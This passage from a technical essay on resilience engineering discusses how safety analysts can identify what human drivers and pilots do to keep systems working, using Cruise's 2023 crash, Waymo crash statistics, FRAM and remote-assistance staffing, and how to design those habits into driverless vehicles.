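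The comparison with a human driver is much clearer after the impact. Exponent, which Cruise was paying, wrote that an alert and attentive driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating. A good driver would behave this way, but the driver of the Nissan hit the woman and fled.

Cruise's engineers had considered having the car stay put. According to the company's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software chose between stopping and pulling over based on the type of collision. It registered a side impact, which called for pulling over. This was meant to get the car out of traffic and into a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that is supposed to reduce the chance of another crash. The software lacked a simpler inference that any driver could make: a woman was in front of me a second ago, I have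 hit something, and I can't see her now. Koopman describes the car as having in effect forgotten her.

Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so a table of component failures would not have included this crash. Both firms excluded safety engineering from their reports, so it is still unknown whether Cruise's analysts ever considered a person trapped under the car.

Cruise issued a software update for 950 vehicles and said it would have kept the car where it was. Koopman thinks the car should at least have needed approval from the remote staff before it moved. In the power cut two years later, cars waiting for approval blocked the junctions. A driver can usually tell these situations apart because she knows why she has stopped.

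### Fewer crashes, and what a crash count omits

The best evidence on injuries suggests that Waymo's driverless cars, at least, are safer than human drivers, and none of these incidents shows that driverless cars are more dangerous. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as claiming 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have, which would be about 92% fewer.

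Peer-reviewed work supports the general claim, for which a company's press statement is weak evidence by itself. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, published *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The paper compares Waymo's driverless miles up to January 2025 with human driving on similar roads in the same places. Waymo's rate of collisions between vehicles at junctions that injured someone was 96% lower, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%. The driverless cars did not do significantly worse in any of the 11 crash types examined.

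The authors' employer has an obvious interest in the result, and the study ends before the power cut and the school-bus recall. The study also provides little evidence about deaths. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, so even average human drivers might have had none or one in the distance studied. Koopman and Widen add that a fair human baseline is hard to establish. Still, only enormous errors in the baseline could turn a reduction of this size into an increase.

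A machine can improve the total and still do worse in situations where people used to adapt. In the following invented example, both columns cover the same mileage:

| Injury crashes | Human drivers | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| In everyday traffic | 990 | 90 |
| In unusual situations | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 140 |

Passengers are much better off with the machine, because the total falls by 86% even though unusual situations have become five times as dangerous. An engineer who found out what drivers had been doing in those situations, and made the machine do the same, could bring the total down to 100, but she would have to know where to look. Kusano and colleagues sort crashes by who hit whom and how, so crashes from unusual situations would be scattered among the 11 types, and a large drop in everyday crashes of each type could hide them.

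Automation can also change who bears the risk. Koopman and Widen imagine a system that halves road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. If 20 of every 100 people killed had been pedestrians, there would now be 50 deaths, 40 of them pedestrians. Waymo's pedestrian figures suggest that nothing like this is happening with its cars. Still, a city might refuse a system that lowers total deaths but shifts risk onto pedestrians, which is why Koopman and Widen want safety to include limits on who bears the risk.

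The comparison leaves out some losses. The ambulance's 40-minute delay involved no collision, so even if the patient had died, a study of crash rates would have recorded no incident for the Waymo car that evening.

### Air taxis and single pilots

Uber's air-taxi plan aimed for full autonomy because pilots make mistakes, and Holbrook and colleagues objected that it ignored what pilots get right. Nemeth and Holbrook (2021), in *Resilience Engineering's Potential for Advanced Air Mobility (AAM)*, extend the objection to the highly automated air traffic that planners expect over the next ten to twenty years. They accept that limiting people's role is meant to prevent mishaps, but think planners must choose the limits carefully to preserve people's successes too. They write that data on work-as-done exist but the people planning the new airspace are not considering them.

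Uber could now point out that Waymo followed similar reasoning on the road and has far fewer injuries than human drivers. That argument has some force for air taxis, because small aircraft crash much more often than airliners and automation has more room to improve safety, but it has much less force for airlines. Boeing's summary for 2007 to 2016 gives 62 fatal accidents in 245.4 million departures. If automation prevented 85% of them, or about 53, it would cancel that gain by causing one new fatal accident in every 4.7 million flights. City drivers have injury crashes so often that a machine can lose several useful human habits and still be safer overall, but airlines have almost no such margin.

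European regulators have considered a smaller step. Manufacturers proposed leaving one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rests, and later perhaps flying with one pilot throughout. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on both ideas. The researchers concluded in 2025 that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate, with present cockpits, that resting one pilot during the cruise is as safe as keeping both on duty. Their concerns included a lone pilot falling ill or asleep, the loss of cross-checking, and the grogginess of a colleague woken in an emergency.

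They also asked what happens when the pilot on duty needs the toilet. If two pilots are awake, the other one watches the aircraft for a few minutes, and neither would think to report this as a contribution to safety.

The finding is about missing proof and does not show that flights with one pilot on duty would have more accidents. It also concerns cockpits designed for two people, so a new design might meet some of the objections. EASA required proof that the reduced crew could match what two pilots provide, including the parts that no accident file contains, whereas Uber's plan started from the accidents that pilots had caused.

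## Which methods can find resilience mechanisms before a system is designed?

A manufacturer that wants to show one pilot can do the work of two first needs a list of what the second pilot does. A company that wants to replace drivers needs a similar list. Interviews, questionnaires, models of the work and recorded data can each supply part of it. These methods are most useful while people still do the job, because there may be nobody to ask later.

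### Interviews about one event

The simplest method is to ask someone about one event they remember. In the case of the junction with dead lights, an interviewer might ask a driver about the last time she came to such a junction. The interviewer could then ask what first made her suspect the lights were out, what she expected to happen, what she did, and what she has done differently since. These follow-up questions cover Hollnagel's four abilities.

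Suppose the driver says she noticed the shop windows were dark, guessed the traffic lights would be out too, and slowed down a block early. A bus was waiting at the junction with a long queue behind it, so she waved the bus and the next car through before she went.

The analyst separates this account into strategies and describes each one under the same headings. Rankin, Lundberg and colleagues (2014), in *Resilience in everyday operations*, set out a framework for analysing how people adapt in high-risk work, and Holbrook and colleagues adapted it for aviation. Applied to the driver, it gives this:

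| Heading | Slowing early | Letting two vehicles through |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy: what she did | Slowed down a block before the junction | Waved on a bus and the car behind it |
| Objective: what she wanted | Time to look before she had to decide | A shorter queue on the busier side |
| Context: conditions and pressures | A power cut after dark, with traffic behind her | No working lights, and drivers growing impatient |
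| Resources: what made it possible | A view of the shops, and the knowledge that they often lose power together with the lights | Drivers who could see her wave and knew what it meant |
| Ability | Monitoring and anticipating | Responding |
| Actors: who took part | The driver alone | Three drivers |

The resources row is probably the most useful one for a designer. A driverless car may see the shops clearly, but it has no reason to slow down without information linking them to the traffic lights. The objective also matters, because it keeps an engineer from copying the action without its purpose. A car that slowed whenever it passed dark windows would slow unnecessarily near shops that were closed for the night.

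Analysts can start with an existing list of strategies. The NASA team started with one that Lay and others had drawn up for power-plant maintenance, with entries such as "anticipate resource gaps" and "manage priorities". Using an existing list saves time and makes interviews easier to compare, but analysts may be tempted to force every action into one of its entries, so it helps to include a heading for actions that fit none of them.

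For some events, the team also drew a map linking the action to its goals, cues and background knowledge. One map showed a crew changing pace because the aircraft ahead was slow. The crew drew partly on knowledge they had gained long before the flight, and some of what they learned became useful only later. An interviewer who asks only about the event itself would miss both.

### The Resilience Analysis Grid

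The Resilience Analysis Grid (RAG), a questionnaire devised by Hollnagel, assesses how well a whole organisation can anticipate, monitor, respond and learn, whereas an interview shows what one person did. Patriarca (2021), in *Resilience Engineering for Sociotechnical Safety Management*, divides its use into four phases. The analysts first define the system, including its boundaries, its people and the period they want to cover. They then choose questions and rewrite them with the help of people who know the work. People who work in the system rate each question, preferably after some training so they don't see the questionnaire as a test of themselves. Finally, the analysts plot the ratings on a star-shaped chart with one axis for each question or ability.

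Patriarca's example comes from a hospital department that gives anaesthetics for brain surgery. Doctors rated seven items about anticipating on a five-point scale from "none" to "completely". One item was how often they had worked on projects to improve patient care around an operation, and another was how interested and well informed they were about research in their field. Resident doctors scored higher than staff on research, which Patriarca attributes to the residents' involvement in trials. He thinks this knowledge helps doctors anticipate trouble, which is plausible, but the questionnaire doesn't test whether doctors who follow research handle a crisis better.

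Suppose a driverless-taxi company wants to replace half of its remote staff with software. It could first ask its managers and the remote staff questions like these, scored from 1 ("none") to 5 ("completely"). The questions and scores are invented.

| Ability | Sample question | Managers | Remote staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipating | How far have we planned for an event that affects most of the cars at once? | 4 | 2 |
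| Monitoring | How far can we tell, within five minutes, that requests are arriving faster than we answer them? | 4 | 4 |
| Responding | How far could we double the number of people answering requests within a quarter of an hour? | 4 | 1 |
| Learning | How far do we change our methods after studying a day that went well? | 2 | 2 |

The three-point gap on responding is the most interesting result. Perhaps the managers are thinking of a written plan to call people in, while the staff know that nobody answers the phone on a Saturday evening. Someone should check this before the company cuts the team.

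According to Patriarca, a RAG chart records how people rated the abilities at one moment rather than measuring resilience itself, which makes it more suitable for comparing groups or dates. An organisation that has never had a serious failure could also score well because its people are confident. The questionnaire would not uncover the driver's habit of looking at shop windows, although an analyst could use the low score for responding to decide where to start asking questions. Patriarca recommends RAG for the organisation as a whole and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) for the details of a process.

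### FRAM at the dead lights

FRAM starts from work that normally succeeds, whereas a fault tree starts from an undesired event. The analyst describes the activities that make the work succeed, which Hollnagel calls functions, and then asks how their ordinary variations affect one another. Sometimes several variations coincide and have a much larger effect together than any would alone. Hollnagel calls this functional resonance, by analogy with the small, well-timed pushes that make a swing go high.

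**Step 1: list the functions and describe them.** The name of each function should be a verb phrase, because it stands for something that somebody or something does. For a human driver at the dead lights, five are enough to begin with: notice the power cut, slow down, show intention, agree who goes next, and cross. The analyst describes each by six aspects. Here is the fourth:

| Aspect | What the analyst asks | "Agree who goes next" |
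|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts it? | Two or more road users are waiting |
| Output | What does it produce? | One of them knows that the others will wait |
| Precondition | What must be true beforehand? | The cars have slowed enough for the drivers to watch one another |
| Resource | What does it need or use up? | Visible signs of what the others intend |
| Control | What guides it? | The four-way-stop rule and local habit |
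| Time | What limits it in time? | It must finish before somebody loses patience |

Beginners often confuse the input with the precondition. An input starts the function, while a precondition must be met before the function can run but does not start it. In a hospital model that Patriarca describes, staff can complete the anaesthesia report only after someone has removed the patient's breathing tube, so the removal is a precondition of the report.

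The aspects also connect the functions, since the output of one function can be any of the other five aspects of another. Analysts treat some functions, such as painting the road markings, as background because they provide conditions for the event and don't change during it.

**Step 2 is to describe how each output varies.** In the simple version of the method, an output can come too early, on time, too late or not at all, and it can be precise, acceptable or imprecise. The table also lists where each output goes.

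| Function | Output | How the output varies | What it feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the power cut | The driver expects dark lights | Late in the daytime, when lamps are off anyway | Input of "slow down" |
| Slow down | The car arrives slowly enough to stop | Late if she sees only the dead lights | Precondition of "agree who goes next" |
| Show intention | Others see a wave, a flash or a creeping car | Imprecise, since a flash can mean "go" or "I'm going" | Resource of "agree who goes next" |
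| Agree who goes next | One driver knows that the others will wait | Late, or not at all, if people keep crossing on foot | Input of "cross" |
| Cross | The junction is free again | Late if the car stops halfway | Precondition of the next car's "cross" |

**Step 3 is to trace how the variations combine.** Suppose a driver coming from the north brakes late. A driver on the east side can't tell whether she will stop, so he waits, although he arrived first. She stops and waits for him because it is his turn. After a few seconds both give up waiting and set off together, although nothing has failed and nobody has done anything unusual.

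In FRAM, an upstream function can amplify the variation of a later one, damp it or leave it unchanged. The late braking amplified the uncertainty about who would go. Drivers can damp that uncertainty by showing what they intend to do. If the driver from the east had crept forward half a metre and she had stayed still, they would have settled who went first in a second or two.

If software replaces the driver from the north, "slow down" becomes more reliable because the car always brakes at the same distance, but "show intention" may disappear unless somebody designs it. An engineer who compared the software with the driver one function at a time would record the improvement but might overlook the loss. In the model, she would find that "agree who goes next" now lacks a resource and that the activity that used to reduce everyone's uncertainty is gone.

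The confirmation check adds another function, "answer the car's request", which needs available remote staff as its resource. Suppose, for illustration, that the staff can answer ten requests a minute. If eight arrive each minute, each gets an answer almost at once. If twelve arrive, the backlog grows by two a minute, so after half an hour 60 requests are waiting and a new one takes six minutes. While a car waits, it holds up the cars behind it, some of which send their own requests. These extra requests delay the "Cross" function further, which leads to still more requests. An analyst who studied only one car and one member of staff would miss this problem.

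**Step 4: decide what to damp and what to preserve.** Late answers need damping. The company could let a car withdraw its request once the way is clear, or send every car news of the power cut, as Waymo later did. The order in which cars cross also varies, but this variation is useful because it lets drivers clear a longer queue. An engineer who saw it only as inconsistency might impose a strict order and make the queue longer. Hollnagel aims to manage variability without eliminating it, so the analyst should write down what each variation achieves before anyone removes it.

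The failure table's remedy for dark traffic lights was to "treat the junction as a four-way stop". FRAM splits that remedy into activities and shows what each needs from the others, including the signals people exchange to make the rule work. It can also represent delays that arise when everything works. But FRAM gives no probabilities, and it is poor at revealing that a camera's picture can freeze, for which the failure table is still the right tool.

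FRAM has a smaller advantage over STPA. STPA's steps would not lead an analyst to the shop windows, whereas FRAM requires her to fill in the input of "slow down". A driver who began to slow before the lights came into view was not responding to seeing them, which is the obvious input. She still needs the interview or the recording to know that this happened. If she fills in the aspects at her desk, her diagram will show work-as-imagined.

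### Searching records for recoveries

Recordings can reveal adjustments that people forget to mention. The NASA team's search for aircraft that were on course to be too fast but slowed down in time suggests a procedure that works elsewhere too:

1. Define a degraded state, meaning one from which the unwanted outcome is much more likely than usual, although it has not happened. An expert can set a threshold, or a program can learn the pattern from past cases.
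2. Find the cases that entered this state and returned to normal.
3. Look at what changed in between, and compare it with cases that did not recover.
4. Ask the people involved why they did it.

A researcher with video of the junction during a power cut could define a standoff as two cars standing still for four seconds with the way clear, and a recovery as one of them crossing within the next five seconds without making anyone brake hard. Suppose she finds 400 standoffs, and a car creeps forward in half of them. Of those 200, 180 (90%) end in a recovery, compared with 120 (60%) of the 200 without creeping. Creeping may help to end standoffs, or drivers may creep mainly when the other driver already seems ready to give way. The video alone can't rule out the second explanation, so she would ask some of the drivers what they had been watching.

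The last step can also correct a misreading of the data. An aircraft that is too high may need to descend steeply, which makes it faster. The recording doesn't show whether the pilot intended the extra speed, so a researcher might count it as a mistake. Holbrook and colleagues explain that pilots commonly trade height for speed on purpose, because they can then lose the speed quickly with the speed brakes, landing gear or flaps.

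Asking pilots about a flight is difficult when the data don't identify them. The FAA's system for pooling safety data removes the airline and the time of flight from much of what it shares. This protects crews from punishment, but it also prevents a researcher from matching a recording with a report or finding the pilot. A company that wants to use this method should decide how researchers can reach its staff before it collects any data. For example, it could appoint someone the staff trust to contact them without passing on their names.

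The procedure finds people recovering from trouble, so it will miss a driver who slowed a block early and never got into a standoff. To detect such drivers, a researcher could compare where drivers start to slow on the night of a power cut with where they start to slow on an ordinary night. If many of them brake before they could have seen that the lights were out, they must be reacting to something else.

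### Comparing the methods

Published comparisons give engineers less guidance on choosing a method than they would like. *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Zio, 2022) compares the four methods on an automatic emergency brake, which detects objects on the road, warns the driver and brakes if necessary. It uses a model of why people accept and use new technology, and considers combining the methods. This helps a team decide which method it would be willing and able to apply, which is a separate question from whether the method would identify what a good driver does to avoid needing the brake.

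*Functional Resonance Analysis in an Overtaking Situation in Road Traffic* (Grabbe, Gales and colleagues, 2021), from the Technical University of Munich, is the fullest application of FRAM to driving. It compares a human driver with an automated car overtaking on a rural road. The researchers built the model from documents and from interviews and observations in a driving simulator, and a group of peers checked it. To find out how the functions vary, they interviewed drivers and automation experts and watched people drive in the simulator. They concluded that developers should aim for automation that adapts to and works with the driver, rather than for full automation.

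That is a strong conclusion to draw from this kind of evidence. The researchers could watch people overtake, but for the automated car they relied on experts' expectations from 2021 or earlier. Waymo's low crash rates since then count against a general preference for keeping the human driver, although they come from cities and are weak evidence about overtaking on country roads. Engineers can more safely use the study's function-by-function comparison of what each driver contributes and where other functions depend on it.

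FRAM also takes a lot of work. Grabbe, Arifagic and Bengler (2022), in *Assessing the reliability and validity of an FRAM model*, say that it needs an experienced team and that the quality of the result depends directly on what the team knows. The number of possible connections also grows quickly. Each function's output could feed any of five aspects of every other function, so n functions have 5 × n × (n − 1) possible connections. That is 100 for the five functions at the junction and 12,250 for 50 functions. Most of these connections don't exist, but the analysts have to decide which do. Patriarca warns that analysis by hand may soon become ineffective for large systems, and researchers have begun to combine FRAM with simulation.

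In 2022, Grabbe and colleagues reported that nobody had formally tested whether two teams using FRAM would produce the same model. They mention a study of how consistently analysts apply STPA and two other methods, but it did not include FRAM. A test would have to allow for agreement by chance. Suppose two analysts classify the same 50 connections, each calling 35 amplifying and 15 damping, and they agree on 40. That is 80% agreement, but chance alone would give 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Cohen's kappa, a common measure, is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that they achieved, which here is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

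Grabbe and colleagues tested whether a FRAM model of overtaking could predict what people do in a driving simulator. They used signal detection theory, which counts correct predictions and false alarms separately. In an invented example, a model predicts trouble in 16 of 40 functions, and observers see trouble in ten, seven of which the model had predicted. The model's hit rate is 7 out of 10, or 70%, and its false-alarm rate is 9 out of the other 30, or 30%. A model with equal hit and false-alarm rates would be no better than guessing.

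They found that their model's predictive validity was limited and that it could not carry over to changed conditions without some adaptation. They also think their procedure has too many limitations to validate a model, and recommend using it to adjust one. A single model can't show how good FRAM is in general, but these findings are a good reason to treat a FRAM diagram as a list of things to check, and not as evidence that a driverless car will cope.

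An engineer who can't use every method could reasonably begin with a dozen interviews and a FRAM model of the few functions that seem to matter most. She would then use STPA to turn the findings into requirements and keep FMEA for the hardware. This order is a judgement, since no study has compared it with another.

### When nobody does the job yet

Some planned operations, such as flying many small air taxis over a city, have no existing version to study. Nemeth and Holbrook want the planners of air taxi operations to use data on how people keep today's airspace working. An engineer can apply this idea one function at a time. Helicopter pilots already land on hospital roofs, and controllers already reroute aircraft around sudden storms, so each can describe part of the future job. But the parts may fit together differently in the new operation. For example, a controller who handles 20 aircraft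 may rely on talking to the pilots, which won't be possible with 200 aircraft that have no pilots.

A team can also model the planned service. Bloomfield and colleagues include a case study of a fictional driverless delivery service. A customer loads a parcel into a vehicle and requests the delivery by phone, the vehicle drives to the address, and the recipient takes the parcel out. If the vehicle breaks down, an operator tries to restart it and, if that doesn't work, sends another. The first specification had ten entries. When the researchers turned it into a FRAM model, coloured to show which organisation was responsible for each function, they realised several important functions were missing.

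They then checked the service against requirements from IEC 62853, a standard for systems whose parts and boundaries keep changing. One requirement was to identify the functions that the service must protect to keep running. After several rounds, the model had more than 20 additional specifications. The researchers also applied STPA to a FRAM model and found the combination suitable for analysing hazards that arise from interactions between components.

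The increase from ten to more than 30 specifications shows that the exercise was worth doing, but it can't all be attributed to FRAM, because the standard also supplied a checklist. A longer specification also doesn't prove that the service would be more resilient. The researchers note that their hazard analysis was preliminary and based on brainstorming, and that some requirements could be judged only once the service was running.

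Although the delivery service is fictional, human couriers do similar work. None of the ten original entries covers how long the vehicle should wait if the recipient doesn't come out. A courier could have raised this, and could also have explained that she leaves parcels with a neighbour, knows which gate sticks and rings the bell twice for a man who is hard of hearing.

If no such person exists, a team can put people in the new role in a simulator and give them disturbances to handle, much as the Munich researchers watched drivers overtake. These people will come up with beginners' solutions, because nobody has had years to develop better ones. The team should therefore record each mechanism it finds this way as an assumption, note what would show it to be wrong, and repeat the interviews as soon as a small trial has given someone real experience of the job.

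## How can a mechanism that people supply be designed into an autonomous system?

Suppose that interviews and video from a power cut show drivers creeping forward at junctions where the traffic lights are out, to settle who goes next. A programmer can't build "creep forward", and a tester can't check it, because it doesn't specify when to start, how far to go and when to give up. Drivers decide these details as they go. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, give the example of driving from York to London and point out that developing an autonomous system means transferring such decisions from human to machine.

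### From a habit to a requirement

An engineer can turn the habit into a requirement by writing down what it is for, what triggers it, what the car does, what the action needs and when it stops working. For the needs, Gorman and Payne (2019), in *Using Resilience to Inform Autonomous System Reliability Assessment*, offer a checklist they wrote with unmanned ships in mind: time, knowledge, readiness, material and energy. Readiness means that the means of responding already exist. The time available determines how much of the other four is enough. With invented figures, the result might look like this:

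| Question | Creeping forward at dark traffic lights |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out whether the others will wait, and show them that the car is about to go, so that the junction keeps clearing |
| Cue | The car has stopped, the lights are dark, the crossing is clear and nobody has moved for three seconds |
| Action | Move forward half a metre at walking pace and watch for a second; cross if everyone else stays still, and stop if anyone moves |
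| Time | About two seconds, before another driver loses patience |
| Knowledge | That the lights are dark and not just hidden, and where everyone near the junction is |
| Readiness | Brakes that stop the car within 30 centimetres, and software that may pass the stop line without a green light |
| Material and energy | Half a metre of free road and hardly any power |
| Stops working when | A bus hides the other drivers, people on foot keep crossing, a police officer is directing traffic, or the other car follows the same rule |

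The purpose stays the same if a later designer prefers another action, such as lighting a sign on the roof. She can then ask whether other drivers understand the sign as well as they understood the creeping.

The last condition is easy to overlook. Two driverless cars from the same company arrive together, wait three seconds and creep forward. Each detects that the other has moved, so both stop, wait three seconds and try again. Human drivers seldom repeat this for long, because one of them is usually quicker or less patient. The engineer can restore that variation by having each car wait a random time between two and five seconds. Her requirement might then read: "When the car has stopped at dark lights, the crossing is clear and nobody has moved for the chosen time, the car shall move forward by at most half a metre, and shall stop within 30 centimetres if anyone else begins to move." A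 tester can stage this situation with one other car. The remaining conditions in the row need their own responses, such as requesting help after three failed attempts.

### Who or what should do the work?

Automating the habit is only one of four choices:

| Choice | At the dark junction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automate it | The car creeps forward by itself | It works only in conditions that somebody described |
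| Keep a person on board | An attendant waves, or drives across | Every car needs one, and the attendant may be out of practice |
| Use a remote person | A helper looks at the car's pictures and answers "go ahead" | Many cars may need help at once |
| Change the environment | The city fits batteries to its traffic lights, or sends police | Somebody has to pay, and batteries run down |

The time row in the requirement rules out remote help with the creeping itself, because a helper who needs 30 seconds cannot take part in a two-second exchange. She could answer a question that allows more time, such as whether the lights are really out.

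A person on board can do both, but is expensive. In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) call pairing one safety driver with one car inefficient at scale, and calculate that a remote centre would be substantially more efficient, even with the self-driving technology of the time. The argument is weaker for an airliner, where a hundred or more passengers share the cost of the second pilot.

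Changing the environment can remove the need for the mechanism. McDermid and colleagues mention London's driverless Docklands Light Railway, which has a good safety record. Physical controls keep people off its tracks and signals govern the trains, so nobody has to wave a train through. A city can't fence off its junctions, but it can make dark junctions less common or tell cars which junctions are dark.

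### How many helpers?

Suppose a company runs 100 cars. Each car requests help once every ten minutes, and a helper needs 30 seconds to answer. Ten requests arrive each minute and take five minutes of work, so five helpers are busy on average. If a power cut raises the rate to one request per car per minute, the company needs fifty helpers.

Even on an ordinary evening, five people would be too few, because they would have no spare time to clear a queue after several requests arrived together. Eight would look comfortable, because if requests arrive at random, a standard queueing formula shows that only about one in six would have to wait, and those waits would average ten seconds.

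During the power cut, those eight helpers can answer only 16 requests a minute. If each car sends one request at a time and stands still while it waits for the answer, each of the 100 cars gets an answer every six and a quarter minutes, drives for half a minute and stands for the rest. At any moment, about 92 are standing in the street.

Fifty helpers would not fully solve the problem, because a car that sends a request every minute and waits 30 seconds for each answer is still stopped half the time. Reducing the number of requests works better. If the cars were told about the power cut and could then answer nine in ten of these questions themselves, each would again send one request every ten minutes, and five helpers would again be busy.

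Bunched requests can cause delays even when the average workload stays the same. If the ten requests of an ordinary minute all arrive at once, the company needs ten helpers to answer them without delay, although only five are busy on average. Daw and colleagues built their staffing method around such batches. In their case, a single car sends several simulated futures to different helpers, but they note that disasters also produce large batches. A safety driver in each car would avoid the shared queue, an advantage that a comparison of average workloads leaves out.

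For comparison, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. If they also took 30 seconds per request, they could answer at most one from each car every 21 minutes. The real limit is probably different, because some of the cars are parked and some of the staff specialise in collisions and emergency services. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies the office questioned, including Waymo and Tesla, refused to disclose how often their cars request help.

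The senator's office also criticises the signal delay between car and helper. The average one-way delay ranges from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds at the companies that gave a figure. That could matter a lot for remote driving, which Tesla allows its staff to do at up to 10 miles per hour. But even half a second is trivial compared with a queue of several minutes when the helper only has to answer a yes-or-no question at a dark junction.

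A company can limit the harm by requiring that a vehicle's safety never depend on a person's answer. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, says it has this requirement. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), a truck that gets no reply carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Wrong answers need a separate safeguard. Every company told the senator's office that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin had followed a wrong answer.

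### Margins and risk on the move

Engineers can also have the machine measure its own margins. In *Resilience Revisited*, a set of slides from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, Trapp (2025) proposes splitting the driving software in two. A "safety player" only prevents harm, intervening as a last resort. A "counter-player" drives, predicts what other road users intend, and is meant to keep the safety player from having to intervene.

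In his example, this reduces the braking distance that the safety monitor protects from 24.1 metres to 9.6. These are the distances a car needs to stop from 50 km/h when braking at 4 and at 10 metres per second squared, roughly a firm stop and an emergency stop. A monitor that assumed the gentler braking would keep intervening in dense traffic. In Trapp's design, the safety player works with what is physically possible and leaves comfort to the counter-player. The safety player also signals how close it is to intervening, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the counter-player can ease off early. Of the designs described here, this comes closest to what the captain did in slowing down before the gap began to close.

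The shorter distance depends on a dry road. If the road allowed braking at only 6 metres per second squared, the car would need about 16 metres. The counter-player provides the extra room. Trapp wants the counter-player to be highly reliable but places it outside the safety-critical path, so a later software update could remove the extra room without breaking any safety requirement. A company that values the margin should make it a separate requirement.

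Trapp also proposes recalculating risk during the drive. Engineers normally rate a malfunction in each situation once, at the design stage, and build to the highest rating. In his example, cruise control that speeds up by itself near a pedestrian crossing rates E4, C3 and S2, which gives ASIL C. On a highway, the ratings are E4, C1 and S3, which give ASIL B. A car that could identify its situation could adjust its behaviour to the current risk. But that identification would also be safety-critical, because mistaking a crossing for open road would produce the wrong rating. The highway's C1 also seems to assume a driver who can brake, so it would not hold for a driverless car. The slides explain the design well but report no road trial.

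### When the car gives up

If neither the software nor a helper can decide what to do, the car enters a minimal risk condition. Several companies told the senator's office that their cars typically pull over when they can't reach a helper in time. The office objects that this assumes the car can get to the side of the road without guidance. The objection is fair for a car stopped halfway across a junction, because it may have stopped there when it couldn't work out a path.

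A fallback therefore needs the same treatment as creeping forward. It is meant to leave everyone safer than continuing would, so a requirement to stop must also specify where. One car stopped at the kerb is harmless, but 92 cars stopping within the same half hour can close a district. Stopping fails as a fallback when it blocks a fire station's exit, and Cruise's crash showed that pulling over fails when a person is under the car. Handing control to a human may also be impracticable or unethical, for example when the passenger is asleep, and McDermid and colleagues devote a separate phase of their method to vehicles that leave the conditions they were designed for in such cases.

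### Searching beyond the listed faults

A designer can list only the failures she thinks of. In *Synthetic Fault Mode Generation for Resilience Analysis and Failure Mechanism Discovery*, Hulse and Irshad (2022) tested a method at NASA that doesn't depend on such a list, using a simulated rover that follows a line on the ground around a bend. Its designers would normally list faults such as a stuck wheel or a disconnected motor. Hulse and Irshad instead varied friction, how well power turns into motion, and how far the steering drifts. They introduced each combination of values halfway through the bend, then grouped the runs by where the rover ended up.

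| Source of the scenarios | Scenarios | Computing time | Groups of outcomes reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults picked by hand | 5 | 0.24 seconds | 3 of 7 (43%) |
| A few values of each quantity, combined | 35 | 0.96 seconds | 5 of 7 (71%) |
| Whole ranges, finely divided | 1,099 | 35.1 seconds | 7 of 7 (100%) |

In some of the 1,099 runs, the rover turned around and followed the line backwards. This happened only at particular values of drift, so a coarse search missed it. A designer who had seen only the hand-picked faults might require the rover to shut down if it strays too far from the line, but a rover following the line backwards never strays, so it would keep going. Hulse and Irshad suggest requiring the rover to stay close to where it should be at each moment, as well as close to the line.

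The 100% figure doesn't rule out outcomes that no run reached, because the groups come from the results themselves, and nearly all of those came from the largest search. One of the seven groups is also just a collection of results that didn't fit the others. The method gives no probabilities, and it will miss the extremes if a designer chooses ranges that are too narrow. Computing time also rises steeply with the number of quantities. Ten values for each of three quantities make 1,000 combinations, but ten values for each of six make a million, which would take about nine hours even with this simple model.

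The search also covered only faults inside the rover. An engineer could adapt it to the driverless taxis by varying the number of dark junctions, the share of cars that send requests, the time each answer takes and the number of helpers. She would probably find the combinations that leave most of the fleet stopped, if she thought to include the helpers in the model.

### Stretching past the design

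Something will eventually fall outside even the widest search for hazards. David Woods uses the term graceful extensibility for a system's ability to stretch when a surprise pushes it to the limit of what it can handle. Its opposite is brittleness, a sudden collapse at that limit. He assumes that resources are always finite and that change never stops, so every car, helper and control room has a limit that events will sooner or later reach, a point he calls saturation. A unit approaching saturation has to notice in time and draw on others with spare capacity, and that capacity must exist before anyone needs it.

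The eight helpers can handle at most 16 requests a minute. A brittle service lets the queue grow once requests exceed that rate, while in a more extensible one a supervisor acts earlier, at 12 requests a minute. She borrows helpers from another city, calls in depot staff who have trained for this, and stops sending cars into the dark district. This requires training and spare staff that the company will seldom use and will be tempted to cut after a quiet year.

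Present systems show some of this ability, but mostly in the people around the vehicles, such as the managers and police who dealt with the San Francisco power cut. Waymo also says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars, which gives it neighbours to draw on. Its account doesn't describe any car finding a new way through. Updating the cars with news of power cuts will probably help in the next one, but it extends the list of events the design covers, which is different from coping with an event that isn't on the list. The NASA search also extends the list rather than coping with events outside it, although Hulse and Irshad present graceful extensibility as the goal.

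Machines that reconfigure themselves come closer to doing what people do. UNDERSEA, an experimental underwater vehicle, generates new combinations of speed and sensor settings when a sensor degrades, and checks them before use. Nobody has to list those combinations in advance, but the vehicle can choose only among settings its software already represents.

### New mechanisms bring new hazards

A part that changes how a machine behaves can also change it for the worse. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, found that most earlier methods looked for hazards in the machine and assumed that the adapting part did its job. They extend STPA to cover both, and sort adaptations by how they affect safety. The car examples here are invented:

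| Type | What the adapting part does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Changes nothing that affects safety | Dims the cabin screen |
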